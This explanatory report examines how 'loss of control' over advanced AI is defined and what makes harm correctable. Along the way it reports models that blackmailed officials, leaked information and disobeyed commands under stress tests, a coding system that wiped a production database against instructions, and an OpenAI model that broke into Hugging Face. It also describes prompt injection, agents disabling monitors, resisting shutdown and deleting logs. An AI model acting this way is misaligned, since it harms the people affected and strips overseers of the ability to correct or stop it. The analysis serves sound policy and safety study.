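# Defining loss of control over advanced AI, and how societies correct technological harm before it becomes irreversible

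## The two questions and the terms they need

Researchers and governments use "loss of control" for situations in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an advanced AI system. The phrase has no agreed meaning, and people often use it for very different events.

People can change their minds about most technologies after adopting them. Although the work is slow and expensive, and doesn't undo the years residents spent living beside the traffic, a city can close a motorway it no longer wants, demolish it and build on the land. An AI system that nobody could stop might not allow such a correction.

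This report addresses two questions: whether anyone can define loss of control well enough to tell when it has happened, and what separates failures that people can correct from those they cannot. Road traffic, city design and industrial chemicals offer a long record of institutions that noticed a harm and had to act before it was too late.

The questions belong together because the seriousness of a loss of control depends largely on whether people can correct the harm. Suppose an AI program with access to a hospital's records starts deleting them, and staff need an hour to cut it off. The hospital loses perhaps a day's work if it keeps backups that the program can't reach, but if the program can delete the backups too, the same hour without control leaves the hospital with no way to recover the records.

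The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, includes the difficulty of correction in its definition of loss of control. In its loss-of-control scenarios, regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. These conditions are quite different, because something that is extremely costly to undo, such as a motorway, can still be undone.

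A starker version of the reasoning comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, relays Russell's account of a conversation with the head of an AI company. The executive expected governments not to intervene before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and he regarded such a disaster as the best case. In the other case, governments would stay out, and a much bigger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe would follow later. The remark is third-hand and anonymous, so it is weak evidence of what executives believe. But it shows how much can depend on recovery, since the speaker preferred a terrible event that people can learn from to a worse one that they can't.

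### Models, systems and agents

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing code and answering scientific questions, whereas a chess program does only one. Developers train the model using deep learning instead of writing its behaviour line by line. The model processes very large amounts of data, and a training algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections, known as weights, when it makes mistakes. Further training then rewards the outputs that developers want. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour. When a trained model misbehaves, there is usually no faulty line of code for an engineer to look for, as there would be with a bug in ordinary software.

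A model needs other software around it before most people can use it. Developers add a chat window, filters for harmful content or web access, and the combination is an AI system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code or online accounts. A person usually states the goal in ordinary language. The model makes a plan, takes an action such as opening a web page or running a program, and uses the result to choose the next action. It continues until it finishes or someone stops it. One popular agent, Manus, can search the web, develop software and make purchases online.

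Unlike a chatbot, which needs a person to act on its output, an agent can make a mistaken payment or delete the wrong file before anyone checks. Agents have also spread quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement of what safety researchers should work on, points to OpenClaw agents, which became popular in 2026 and raised security concerns. It describes safety practices around agents as immature.

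### Who can direct or stop a system

Several parties normally have some power over an AI system, and each holds a different part of it.

The developer trains the model and can retrain it or add restrictions. If the model runs only on servers the developer controls, the developer can also withdraw it from everyone at once. The deploying company, often a separate firm, puts the model into a product. A shop's customer-service chatbot, for example, may run on a model that another company built. The deploying company decides what the system can access and what it is allowed to do, such as run code, move money or open accounts. Users set the task and can interrupt it if they are watching.

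States can make rules for all of these parties, but many of those rules don't exist yet. In a briefing for a parliamentary debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library noted that the UK had no legislation specific to AI. In its guidance to regulators, the government calls it vital to be able to intervene in a system's operations and potentially interrupt them. But guidance does not create an off switch, which some campaigners want. The briefing lists a proposal from the Centre for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, for countries to set up matching off switches for systems that have evaded human control. The group also wants companies that rent out computing power to be liable for escaped systems running on their machines.

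Open-weight models change this division of powers because anyone can download their weights. The developer cannot recall them, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and people can run them where nobody is monitoring. Shutting down one copy leaves the others running. An AI company keeps full power to stop systems it uses only in-house, but outsiders know little about them.

All of this concerns formal power. Oversight means watching what a system does and being able to intervene, which also takes time and attention. An agent may finish its work before a person has understood the first step.

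### Misalignment, misuse and unauthorised action

Misalignment is a system's pursuit of objectives its developers or users did not intend. It requires neither malice nor consciousness. Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, said in October 2025 that AI may never "mean" harm but that ignoring its potential to cause harm would be reckless.

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways in which misalignment can arise. One is that developers may train a system on an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, the stand-in was human evaluators' approval of the answers AI systems gave. Training on this feedback made the systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but not better at producing correct answers.

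A model may instead draw the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward during training, so the reward had not distinguished between the two goals.

The House of Lords Library cites a more serious case than a game character missing a coin. Researchers gave autonomous models harmless business goals inside a hypothetical company. Under stress testing, models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. Since the company was fictional and the test deliberately put the models under pressure, the result is evidence that such behaviour is possible, but doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

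It is also unclear whose intentions count, because a system may follow its user's wishes perfectly while breaking its developer's rules or harming everyone else.

Plenty of harm from AI involves no misalignment. If an agent sends a company's money to a stranger because a criminal told it to, this is misuse, meaning that a person intended the harm and used the system as a tool. If the agent sends the money because it misread an account number, this is a malfunction, meaning that it failed to operate as intended. If an employee asked the agent only to draft a list of payments, but it found a password and made the payments itself, it acted outside its authority even if every payment was correct, because nobody had allowed it to pay anyone.

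Real cases will not always fit into one category. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a website or database, and an agent that reads them acts against its user's wishes. This is both misuse by the attacker and unauthorised action by the agent. People could also deliberately build or instruct a system to escape control. Bengio and colleagues place loss of control under malfunctions, which is slightly odd because a system that evaded every attempt to stop it might be pursuing the wrong goal very effectively.

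An agent can take an unauthorised action without causing a loss of control, for example if a supervisor shuts it down a minute later. Bengio and colleagues separate their scenarios from such everyday cases, in which present systems behave in ways that nobody wanted.

### An old worry

Concern about machines that people cannot stop is much older than advanced AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular assumption that people must always be able to interfere with a machine because they made it. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the author of *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. As modest evidence, he cited checkers programs that could, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, beat their programmers with tactics the programmers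 had not foreseen.

Wiener argued that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and that criticism is useless by then. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but give him no sense of his own position, so he cannot stand up. An operator with a hand on the switch is in much the same state if he does not know when to press it.

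Wiener's most everyday example involves no great speed. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have halted the line on any day of those six months, but he did not know he needed to.

Wiener therefore warned that if a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for people to interfere, its users had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He reasoned from board games and fables, and had no example of a machine that had escaped human control. His warning connected misalignment to irreversibility decades before the term "misalignment" came into common use.

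The political theorist Langdon Winner moved the worry from single machines to whole societies. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) used the title as a label for every claim that technology has somehow slipped out of human control, and he found such claims among novelists, physicists, biologists and economists. His subject included factories, bureaucracies and large networks as well as devices. His central move was to replace the question "Who governs?" with "What governs?", as quoted in *Reframing Technocracy* (2018), a blog post on the book. He wanted to know whether certain constraints and requirements effectively run an advanced society, whoever holds office.

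He also noted that the phrase "out of control" interests people only because they expected the thing to be under control, an expectation not every culture has shared. A claim that control has been lost therefore depends on an idea, usually unstated, of who had control before and how much they had.

Winner granted that objections to his theme like those of George Kateb and Seymour Melman make a great deal of sense. Kateb, a political theorist, dismissed the idea of machines with a will of their own as stale fear and hatred of machinery. Melman, a critic of the American military economy, objected that people may be captives, "but only of other men", and that talk of runaway weapons makes it harder to do anything about the people in charge.

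His own most damning example is Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. An AI company whose agent broke into someone else's computers would be similarly tempted to blame the agent rather than the people who gave it the means to do so.

### Why the definition matters now

For Wiener and Winner, the exact definition of loss of control made little practical difference. It matters more now, partly because experts disagree about whether loss of control has already begun. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. After an OpenAI model broke into the AI model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Gardels announced that AI had entered a "loss-of-control transition".

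He took the term from Russell, who uses it for the passage to a state in which people have no say in what happens. Russell adds that an earlier threshold is much harder to see. It is crossed when the time left before that state becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. He reports that most people he talks to think the world has passed this threshold, though this is an impression from conversations, not a measurement. The judgements of Bengio's group and of Gardels differ in date, but they also use different standards for when the term applies, so new facts alone would not settle the matter.

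Governments and companies need an agreed definition of loss of control to prepare for emergencies. RAND, a research organisation, studied emergency preparedness for loss of control on behalf of the British government and published its recommendations in July 2025. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, RAND recommended that governments work with developers and others to establish a clear, shared definition and criteria for detecting an event. It also recommended that developers prepare procedures for raising the alarm and measures for rapid containment, and that governments consider making reports mandatory.

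Everything else on that list depends on the definition. Engineers cannot write an emergency plan without knowing which event triggers it, and a law that imposes a duty to report likewise needs a threshold. Risk assessors cannot estimate the probability of an undefined outcome, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* now devotes a section to loss-of-control risk assessment. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to say how likely a model must be to undermine control before compulsory safeguards are justified.

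A reporting threshold can be set too low or too high. If regulators required a report each time an agent exceeded its permissions, they would probably receive many reports of minor errors and might overlook a serious one. If they required reports only once control could not be regained, the first report would come too late for them to act on.

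## What it means to be in control

Defining loss of control first requires defining control. Engineers have the simplest definition, a feedback loop.

### The feedback loop

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the temperature someone has chosen, and switches the heating on or off. The next measurement includes the effect of the heating, so the thermostat can correct its own errors. A heater on a timer doesn't measure the temperature, so it will run even on a warm afternoon.

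Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, call the three parts of the loop sensing, decision-making and intervention. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay suppliers' invoices. The company senses what the agent does through a log of payments, a clerk compares the log with the orders and decides whether anything is wrong, and the company intervenes by cancelling a payment or withdrawing the agent's access to the bank account. Each part can fail while the other two work. The log may leave out payments from a second account, or the clerk may see a strange payment and assume that somebody approved it. She may also spot the mistake at once but be unable to reverse the transfer because only the bank can do so and it is closed.

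The clerk also needs an accurate picture of how the payments work. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued in 1970 that a good regulator must have a model of what it regulates. Chin and colleagues give the example of a bus company that cuts routes using data from its timetable app. The data may be correct but still leave out many older passengers, who don't use the app.

Meanwhile the agent runs its own loop, and can complete it many times before the clerk looks at the log. In another of Chin and colleagues' examples, a security guard passes an entrance every three minutes, which gives an intruder two and a half minutes to break in. Likewise, if the clerk reviews the log weekly, an agent that pays bills in seconds goes unwatched for nearly a week.

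Safety engineers have built a method on this picture, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) applies it to AI. Engineers list the limits a system must stay within and say control has failed when the system operates outside them. An AI system can be either the supervisor or the system that people supervise. An accident can happen without any part breaking. For example, the payments agent might settle every invoice on the day it arrives, exactly as its developers trained it to, and empty the account just before wages are due.

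### How many responses a controller needs

A control loop can work as designed and still be too weak. Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, stated this idea precisely in 1956 with his law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities.

A household wants a room at 20°C and has a heater with four settings, which make the room 0, 5, 10 or 15 degrees warmer than the air outside. The outdoor temperature can be any of eight values, from −15°C to 20°C in steps of five. One of the settings brings the room to 20°C when it is 5, 10, 15 or 20 degrees outside, but none does at the four lower temperatures.

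With any one setting, different outdoor temperatures produce different indoor temperatures, so each setting can bring the house to 20°C from only one outdoor temperature. Four settings can therefore deal with at most four of the eight outdoor temperatures, and the rest leave the house at some other temperature. The same reasoning applies to any target, so no choice of settings leaves fewer than two possible indoor temperatures. In general, the number of outcomes that remain is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, which here is 8 ÷ 4 = 2. In bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, three bits of disturbance minus two bits of response leave one bit of outcome that the heater can't remove. Four settings are enough if the household can accept both indoor temperatures, but it needs eight to always get the same one.

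The limit holds only if each response leads to different outcomes for different disturbances, and some responses lead to the same outcome for many. A locked door keeps out both burglars and stray dogs. Much of an off switch's appeal is that it works in a similar way. It stops an agent that is stealing data and an agent that is merely confused, and the operator doesn't need to know which one it is. But it also stops the useful work, and it can't retrieve data the agent has already sent. If a company wants its invoices paid correctly, the switch gives it only two responses, on and off, to a great many kinds of mistake.

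Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A heater may be powerful enough for a blizzard but still leave the room cold because its owner capped the power to save fuel. Similarly, a company may have a working off switch that no manager dares to press, because shutting down the system would also stop every order.

### Setting goals as well as reaching them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the outcomes aren't inevitable. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Nobody controls whether they win a fair lottery, because winning is possible but can't be done reliably. By this definition, a thermostat isn't in control of anything either, because the household sets its goal. Those who set goals can be people, firms, loose groups such as a research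 community, or AI systems that behave in a sufficiently goal-directed way, whether or not those systems are conscious.

Chin and colleagues care about whether people can still get the things they want, such as a reliable food supply, whereas "control" in debates about AI usually means only the power to direct or stop a system. People could lose this kind of control without any AI system gaining it. For example, fake evidence is easy to make with AI and hard to check, so a court that receives enough of it may no longer be able to reach sound verdicts.

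The definition comes with four requirements: the ability to set and change goals, a working loop, requisite variety and aligned subsystems.

Changing goals matters as much as setting them. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can save most of his holiday by booking a later flight, but he may lose all of it if he insists on the original one. Governments can also fail to change their goals, for instance when a deadlocked parliament can't pass any bill. AI systems can make goals harder to change. A company that has paid a lot for a system that pursues a single objective may keep that objective to avoid replacing the system.

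The payments firm Klarna illustrates a shortage of variety. Its AI assistant handled a reported 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Klarna cut back on hiring, but service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive conceded that the cuts had gone too far and promised to rehire. Ashby's law suggests why the early figures were misleading. Routine questions come in only a few kinds, so handling millions of them is little evidence of how a system will cope with rare ones.

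Finally, control requires the parts to be aligned with each other. A delivery company's drivers have goals of their own. The company isn't affected if a driver wants to learn the guitar in the evenings, but if he wants to steal the parcels, it may have lost control of the delivery even though he has complete control of the lorry. The company could impose strict rules, but a driver who may never leave the set route can't get round a closed road. Chin and colleagues see this as a general trade-off, in which tighter alignment usually reduces the ability to respond to surprises.

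The four requirements overlap, as Chin and colleagues admit. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. The seal lacked the capacity to cope with the cold, and NASA's pressure for frequent launches conflicted with launching safely. Either can correctly be blamed for the accident. The requirements are useful as a checklist for investigators, but they don't sort accidents into four separate kinds.

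Chin and colleagues' most useful claim is that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. They illustrate this with the *Titanic*. The ship could have stayed afloat with four compartments flooded, in which case the crew would have lost control of those compartments but still controlled the voyage. The iceberg opened five. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably still have reached New York, though late. The actual survivors lost their luggage and were delayed, but they could still pursue their larger goals. Whether control was lost on the *Titanic* therefore depends on whose control and which goal we mean.

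### A taxi and an army

A taxi passenger controls the journey even though the driver controls the car. She chooses the destination and reliably gets there, and if she remembers halfway that she left her passport at home, she can send the car back. She doesn't steer or brake, and she may not know the best route. Chin and colleagues express control as a function that takes a goal and a system for reaching it and returns yes or no. The answer can be yes for one goal and no for another, even if one is part of the other. For example, the passenger may be able to reach the station by nine but unable to make a stubborn driver avoid the ring road.

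But suppose the driver was going to the station anyway and would have ignored any other instruction. The trip would look the same, and the passenger wouldn't discover that she had no control unless she changed her mind.

A parliament sets the army's budget, makes the laws that govern it and, in many countries, approves deployments, but it doesn't decide where each patrol goes. When the army does what parliament wants, the officers may be obeying, or they may simply agree. The difference appears when parliament orders something the officers hate, such as halving their number. If they resist, parliament can use votes, laws and dismissals, but each of these works only if armed people go along with it. A parliament controls its army if enough soldiers would obey an unwelcome order, and years of obedience to welcome orders are weak evidence that they would. Similarly, a model's good behavior in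 testing is weak evidence that an AI company controls it.

### From literal orders to no orders

In 2020, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished four types of control over AI by how a system treats instructions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. The differences are easy to see in a self-driving taxi whose passenger says, "Drive me to the station."

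Under explicit control, the car follows the order literally and might drive onto the platform. Implicit control adds basic common sense, so the car stops at the entrance. Under intention-based control, which Yampolskiy calls "aligned control", the car infers what the passenger probably wants, so if no trains are running from that station, it takes her to another one. Under delegated control, the car acts without an order. It turns up on Monday morning and takes her to the dentist because it calculates that she would approve.

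The passenger has less say over the car at each step along this scale, but the car becomes less likely to do something absurd or dangerous by taking her literally. Yampolskiy regards purely explicit control as unsafe for that reason. It is also sometimes impossible, since no system can obey the order "Disobey me". He counts full delegation, at the other end of the scale, as a loss of control because the system no longer follows anyone's commands or intentions. Under Chin and colleagues' more lenient definition, a passenger could still be in control of her journeys if a delegated car reliably gives her what she wants and goes elsewhere when she tells it to.

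Uuk and colleagues adopt the middle of Yampolskiy's scale, saying that developers have lost control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. They add that nobody can fully control a system with some autonomy, because nobody can reliably control actions they can't predict. This seems too strong. A shepherd with a dog, to use Chin and colleagues' example, can move a flock without directing each sheep, even though he can't predict what each one will do. He only has to predict that the flock will end up in the right field. Unpredictability matters when it could lead to a result people can't accept. An agent with access to a bank account has far more ways to surprise people than a sheep does.

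### Oversight and alignment

Oversight is one means of control, but people can have either without the other. Nobody watches the thermostat while a household sleeps, yet the bedroom stays at the temperature the household chose.

Starbucks Korea had the opposite problem. On 18 May 2026, the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, it launched a "Tank Day" promotion for a tumbler, with a slogan that many people read as mocking the country's democracy movement. An AI tool had allegedly produced the slogan. As Chin and colleagues recount, seven people took part in a four-stage approval process. Some reportedly signed off without opening the attachments, and someone added the slogan later without sending it for approval. A boycott followed, and the chief executive lost his job. The company had plenty of oversight on paper, but it didn't prevent the promotion from insulting customers. Reviewers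 who don't open the attachments arguably aren't overseeing anything, but careful reviewers can fail too. An engineer who reads every line an agent writes and can block any of it still has little control if she can't tell sabotage from ordinary code.

Control also differs from alignment. Uuk and colleagues note that people might still control a misaligned system through sufficient safety measures. For example, an agent that would copy itself to other computers if it could is misaligned, but it is under control for the moment if it runs on a machine with no network connection and a person checks everything it produces. By Ashby's law, that control lasts only while the barriers can cope with whatever the agent is able to try.

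Whether alignment is enough for control is more contentious. Uuk and colleagues hold that it is, because a system perfectly aligned with its developer stays controllable. That is reasonable if control means only the power to direct or stop the system, and if the developer is the one who wants that power. A shopkeeper who rents the system may find that it serves its developer and ignores her. Under Chin and colleagues' wider definition, even the developer needs more than alignment, because an aligned system may still lack the means to do what the developer wants.

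### Whether anyone had control to lose

Lee (2021), in *Are We Losing Control?*, rejects the assumption that people had some control in the first place: "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." Edward Lee, an engineer who had written software for 40 years, writes that for most of that time he believed his programs were purely the result of his own decisions. He came to think that the tools, libraries and programming languages he used had shaped his programs more than he had, and that a program's survival depended largely on the culture into which he released it.

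Lee calls the belief he gave up "digital creationism" and replaces it with evolution. He draws on the French philosopher Alain, who wrote of Breton fishing boats that builders copy the ones that come back, while badly made boats sink before anyone can copy them, so the sea really designs the boats. Engineers likewise produce mutations, and users and markets select among them. Users change in turn, so anyone trying to steer technology faces changing conditions. Lee also asks who "we" refers to, and finds it absurd that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything.

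The argument is persuasive about the direction of technology as a whole, but much less so about particular systems. A bank that can switch off its payment software controls it, however that software evolved. Even Lee concludes that people can nudge the process through incentives, penalties and education, much as gentle nudges can redirect a supertanker. That gives people some control over the process, which they could lose.

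Chin and colleagues reply that control comes in degrees. They accept that nobody has absolute control, because no goal is certain, any loop can break down, the world can always produce a disturbance that nobody prepared for, and people who delegate work also hand over some power. But if only absolute control counted, no driver would ever have controlled a car. The theorists Watson and Brezovec argue that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system and should attune themselves to it instead of trying to command it. Chin and colleagues similarly reply that observing how a system works and shaping its conditions is very close to what they mean by control.

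Milton Mueller, a political economist, raises a different objection. In a post for the Internet Governance Project, he argues that people and institutions control AI, and that talk of runaway machines distracts from them. He separates three orders of control. First-order control is the kind a person has when eating out of hunger, or a missile has when homing in on the target its user chose. Second-order control arises through laws, languages and prices among many people who depend on one another, and nobody in particular runs it. Third-order control is public policy, a collective and rather clumsy attempt to change what the other two produce. In Mueller's view, AI adds no new controller, because machines have no values until people supply them, and people can switch them off.

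Mueller is convincing about responsibility. When armed drones attacked soldiers in Libya in 2020, people had built them and chosen what they should attack, and those people are to blame for the result. But people can be responsible for a weapon without being able to control it. A UN report said that the drones could attack without a data connection to their operator, and an operator with no connection can't call a weapon back. Mueller also claims that AI "cares" only about what people tell it to. The coin-collecting agent that ran to the coin's old location is a small counterexample, since nobody had told it to prefer that spot. Mueller could rightly reply that its developers made a mistake, but that makes little practical difference if people can't detect such a mistake or undo it in time.

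In his newer essay *Control*, Mueller adds that a society is neither a machine nor an animal and has no single steersman. He cites Cybersyn, the attempt by Salvador Allende's government in Chile in the 1970s to run the economy from a central computing hub, which never gathered enough data even to monitor it. This is a problem for Chin and colleagues when they extend their definition to humanity. They admit that humanity has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed loop, and say its goals emerge from the interaction of billions of people. It is hard to see how anyone could check whether such goals had been achieved. Claims about loss of control are easier to test when they name an institution and a task, such as a court that has to verify evidence or a regulator that has to withdraw a product.

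### How much the definition lets in

Chin and colleagues let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as plausible and reliable, so people can stay in control under this definition by settling for less ambitious goals. One of their examples of resetting a goal is a job applicant who, after enough rejections, decides to claim unemployment benefits instead. He may reliably get them, but few people would say he is in control of his working life. A newspaper that gave up trying to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones could likewise achieve all its remaining goals. Chin and colleagues can answer that losing the ability to set goals in one area is a partial loss of control. But then someone has to judge which goals people ought to be able to pursue, which Chin and colleagues deliberately avoid doing in their definition.

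The definition also covers many everyday cases. Their examples of failed alignment include a chef and an assistant who both salt the same meal, and a married couple who drift apart. An ordinary disappointment doesn't count, because attainable goals can still fail, and someone who misses out on one job and applies for the next hasn't lost control. They acknowledge that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time, and that AI far below superintelligence can cause it. It doesn't have to cause harm, since a thermostat can break on a mild day and leave nobody cold.

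That breadth helps an investigator find out which part failed, for whom and at what level. But the definition is too broad to trigger an emergency plan or a duty to report, because oversalted soup and an AI system that nobody can stop would both qualify. Telling the two apart requires further measures, such as how badly an event affects people and how hard it is to interrupt.

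## How reports and laws define loss of control over AI

Reports and laws on AI define loss of control much more narrowly than Chin and colleagues do, because their definitions apply only to AI systems. But some of these definitions cover a chatbot that ignores an instruction, while others cover only systems that people may never be able to stop.

### The official wordings

Bengio and colleagues (2026) use "loss of control" for scenarios in which general-purpose systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition of their report said only that there was "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that this left it unclear whether the term covers scenarios in which people can regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great cost.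 The 2026 wording includes such scenarios. Charlotte Stix, who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, also helped write the 2026 edition.

Stix and colleagues quote two similar wordings from 2025. The first, from that year's Singapore Consensus, refers to advanced systems "such as AGI" that "come to operate outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* drops AGI but keeps the rest of the sentence. The second wording is from a statement that experts from universities, AI companies and independent organisations signed in Shanghai, at a meeting in the International Dialogues on AI Safety series. It is about general-purpose systems that "come to operate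 outside of anyone's control, posing catastrophic and existential risks".

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

Lawmakers and regulators describe loss of control quite differently. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, lists it as a systemic risk and describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models should identify,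 respond to and report.

The longest definition is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It applies when an AI system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", acts against its instructions, alters safety constraints without authorisation, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, or subverts oversight or shutdown. It also applies when a system "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

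| Text | What is lost | Who loses it | Is harm required? | Is recovery ruled out? | How capable must the system be? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Control of any kind | Everyone | No | No, but it must be at least extremely costly | General-purpose |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Human control | People in general | No | There must be no clear path to it | Advanced, "such as AGI" |
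| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Human control, including control that people hand over | People in general | No | There must be no clear path to it | Advanced |
| Shanghai statement, 2025 | Control of any kind | Everyone | No, but there must be catastrophic and existential risks | No | General-purpose |
| Somani and colleagues | Adequate constraint through oversight | Whoever oversees the system | Consequences must be unintended and potentially catastrophic | No | Autonomous and general-purpose |
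| European Commission | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | "Humans" | No | No | No level in the definition, but the code covers only the most advanced models |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Compliance with instructions, rules, scope or goals | Designers or operators | Only for the last item on the list | No | Any AI system |

### A chatbot that breaks a rule

Suppose a furniture shop tells its chatbot never to offer discounts. A customer keeps asking, and the chatbot gives him 10% off a sofa. The shop notices the next morning and switches the chatbot off.

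This is a loss of control under the Hawley-Blumenthal wording, because the chatbot broke a rule its operator had set. It falls far short of Bengio and colleagues' definition, because the shop could stop the chatbot at any time and lost only 10% of the price of a sofa.

A definition this broad is awkward for the bill, which would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such incidents are. If every broken rule counts, they are practically certain, and the evaluation would not help Congress judge the chance of a dangerous system that nobody can stop. Minor breaches may still be worth recording, because some may be early signs of worse ones. The senators could make this argument for their definition, and Stix and colleagues also think that some small failures may be "canaries in the coal mine". But evaluators can record minor breaches without giving them the same name as the disaster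 they might warn of.

The bill's closing words about harm to humanity most naturally apply only to the last item in the list, because they follow that item and semicolons separate the items. A court could still narrow the bill by deciding that those words apply to the whole list.

The European wording is harder to apply to the shop. Read literally, it covers the case, because the shop couldn't "reliably direct" its chatbot. Stix and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a coding system wiped a production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. They argue that the code's drafters probably didn't mean to include such events, partly because the scenarios they found in the research literature are all far worse. But the literature shows what researchers worry about, not what the drafters meant. Their better argument comes from the code itself, which says a systemic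 risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The sale of a cheap sofa meets neither condition.

The European Commission also lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" as a characteristic that contributes to systemic risk but isn't essential to it. A failure that affected the whole market could therefore count as a loss of control even if engineers fully fixed it within a week.

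### Who loses control, and to what

If thieves copy a model's weights and run it on their own servers, the developer can no longer direct or stop that copy, but the thieves can. Bengio and colleagues' definition doesn't apply to this case, because it covers only systems outside "anyone's control". The European wording leaves it unclear whether the thieves are among the "humans" who must have lost the ability to direct or stop the model. An emergency team would want to know whether anyone controls the copy, because it should look for criminals if someone does, but there may be no one to look for otherwise.

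The definitions also differ on whether the consequences have to be potentially harmful. A system that escaped and only copied itself between idle computers could meet Bengio and colleagues' definition without hurting anyone. Under RAND's definition, someone would first have to show that the consequences were potentially catastrophic. Leaving harm out of the definition lets people declare an emergency before the damage starts.

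Stix and colleagues found several researchers who go further on capability than any of the texts in the table, connecting loss of control with AI that is more intelligent than people, or with superintelligence. Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". As part of a definition this is nearly circular, since the obvious way to find out whether a machine is capable enough to escape control is to see whether it does. But requiring superintelligence is worse, because it would exclude a case where a mediocre system locked engineers out of a power grid because somebody had given it far too much access.

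Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by treating capability as one of three conditions that make a loss of control possible. The system must also tend to use its abilities harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so.

### Active and passive loss of control

In an active loss of control, the AI system works against human oversight, for example by disabling a monitor or resisting a shutdown. In a passive one, people stop exercising oversight they still formally hold. Bengio and colleagues limit their discussion of loss of control to the active kind and cover over-reliance on AI mostly under risks to human autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts both kinds as loss of control.

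Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to recommend which patients can go home. At first the doctors check each recommendation against the patient's notes. A year later they approve most of them within seconds. The hospital can still switch the system off, so under the European wording it has not lost control, even though the doctors' judgement no longer has much effect on who goes home.

People easily slip into relying on AI. In a randomised experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. In another study, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. Although this is only one study, it is more relevant to recovery because it suggests that switching a system off doesn't immediately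 restore the skills people need to manage without it.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, counts a system as causing active loss of control even if it undermines human control unintentionally. An agent that deletes log files to free up disk space makes its actions as hard to review as one that deletes them to conceal what it did.

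The same report distinguishes losing control *of* AI from losing control *to* AI, and illustrates both with the Soviet Union. Citizens who had supported the Bolsheviks' promises lost control to the party as they gradually ceded property and free speech. Nobody fully controlled how the political system developed, and eventually its leaders were maintaining it mainly for its own sake. The comparison is loose because much of the control that Soviet citizens lost went to other people, who could be blamed and eventually replaced. If an AI system took over the same functions, there might be nobody to blame or replace.

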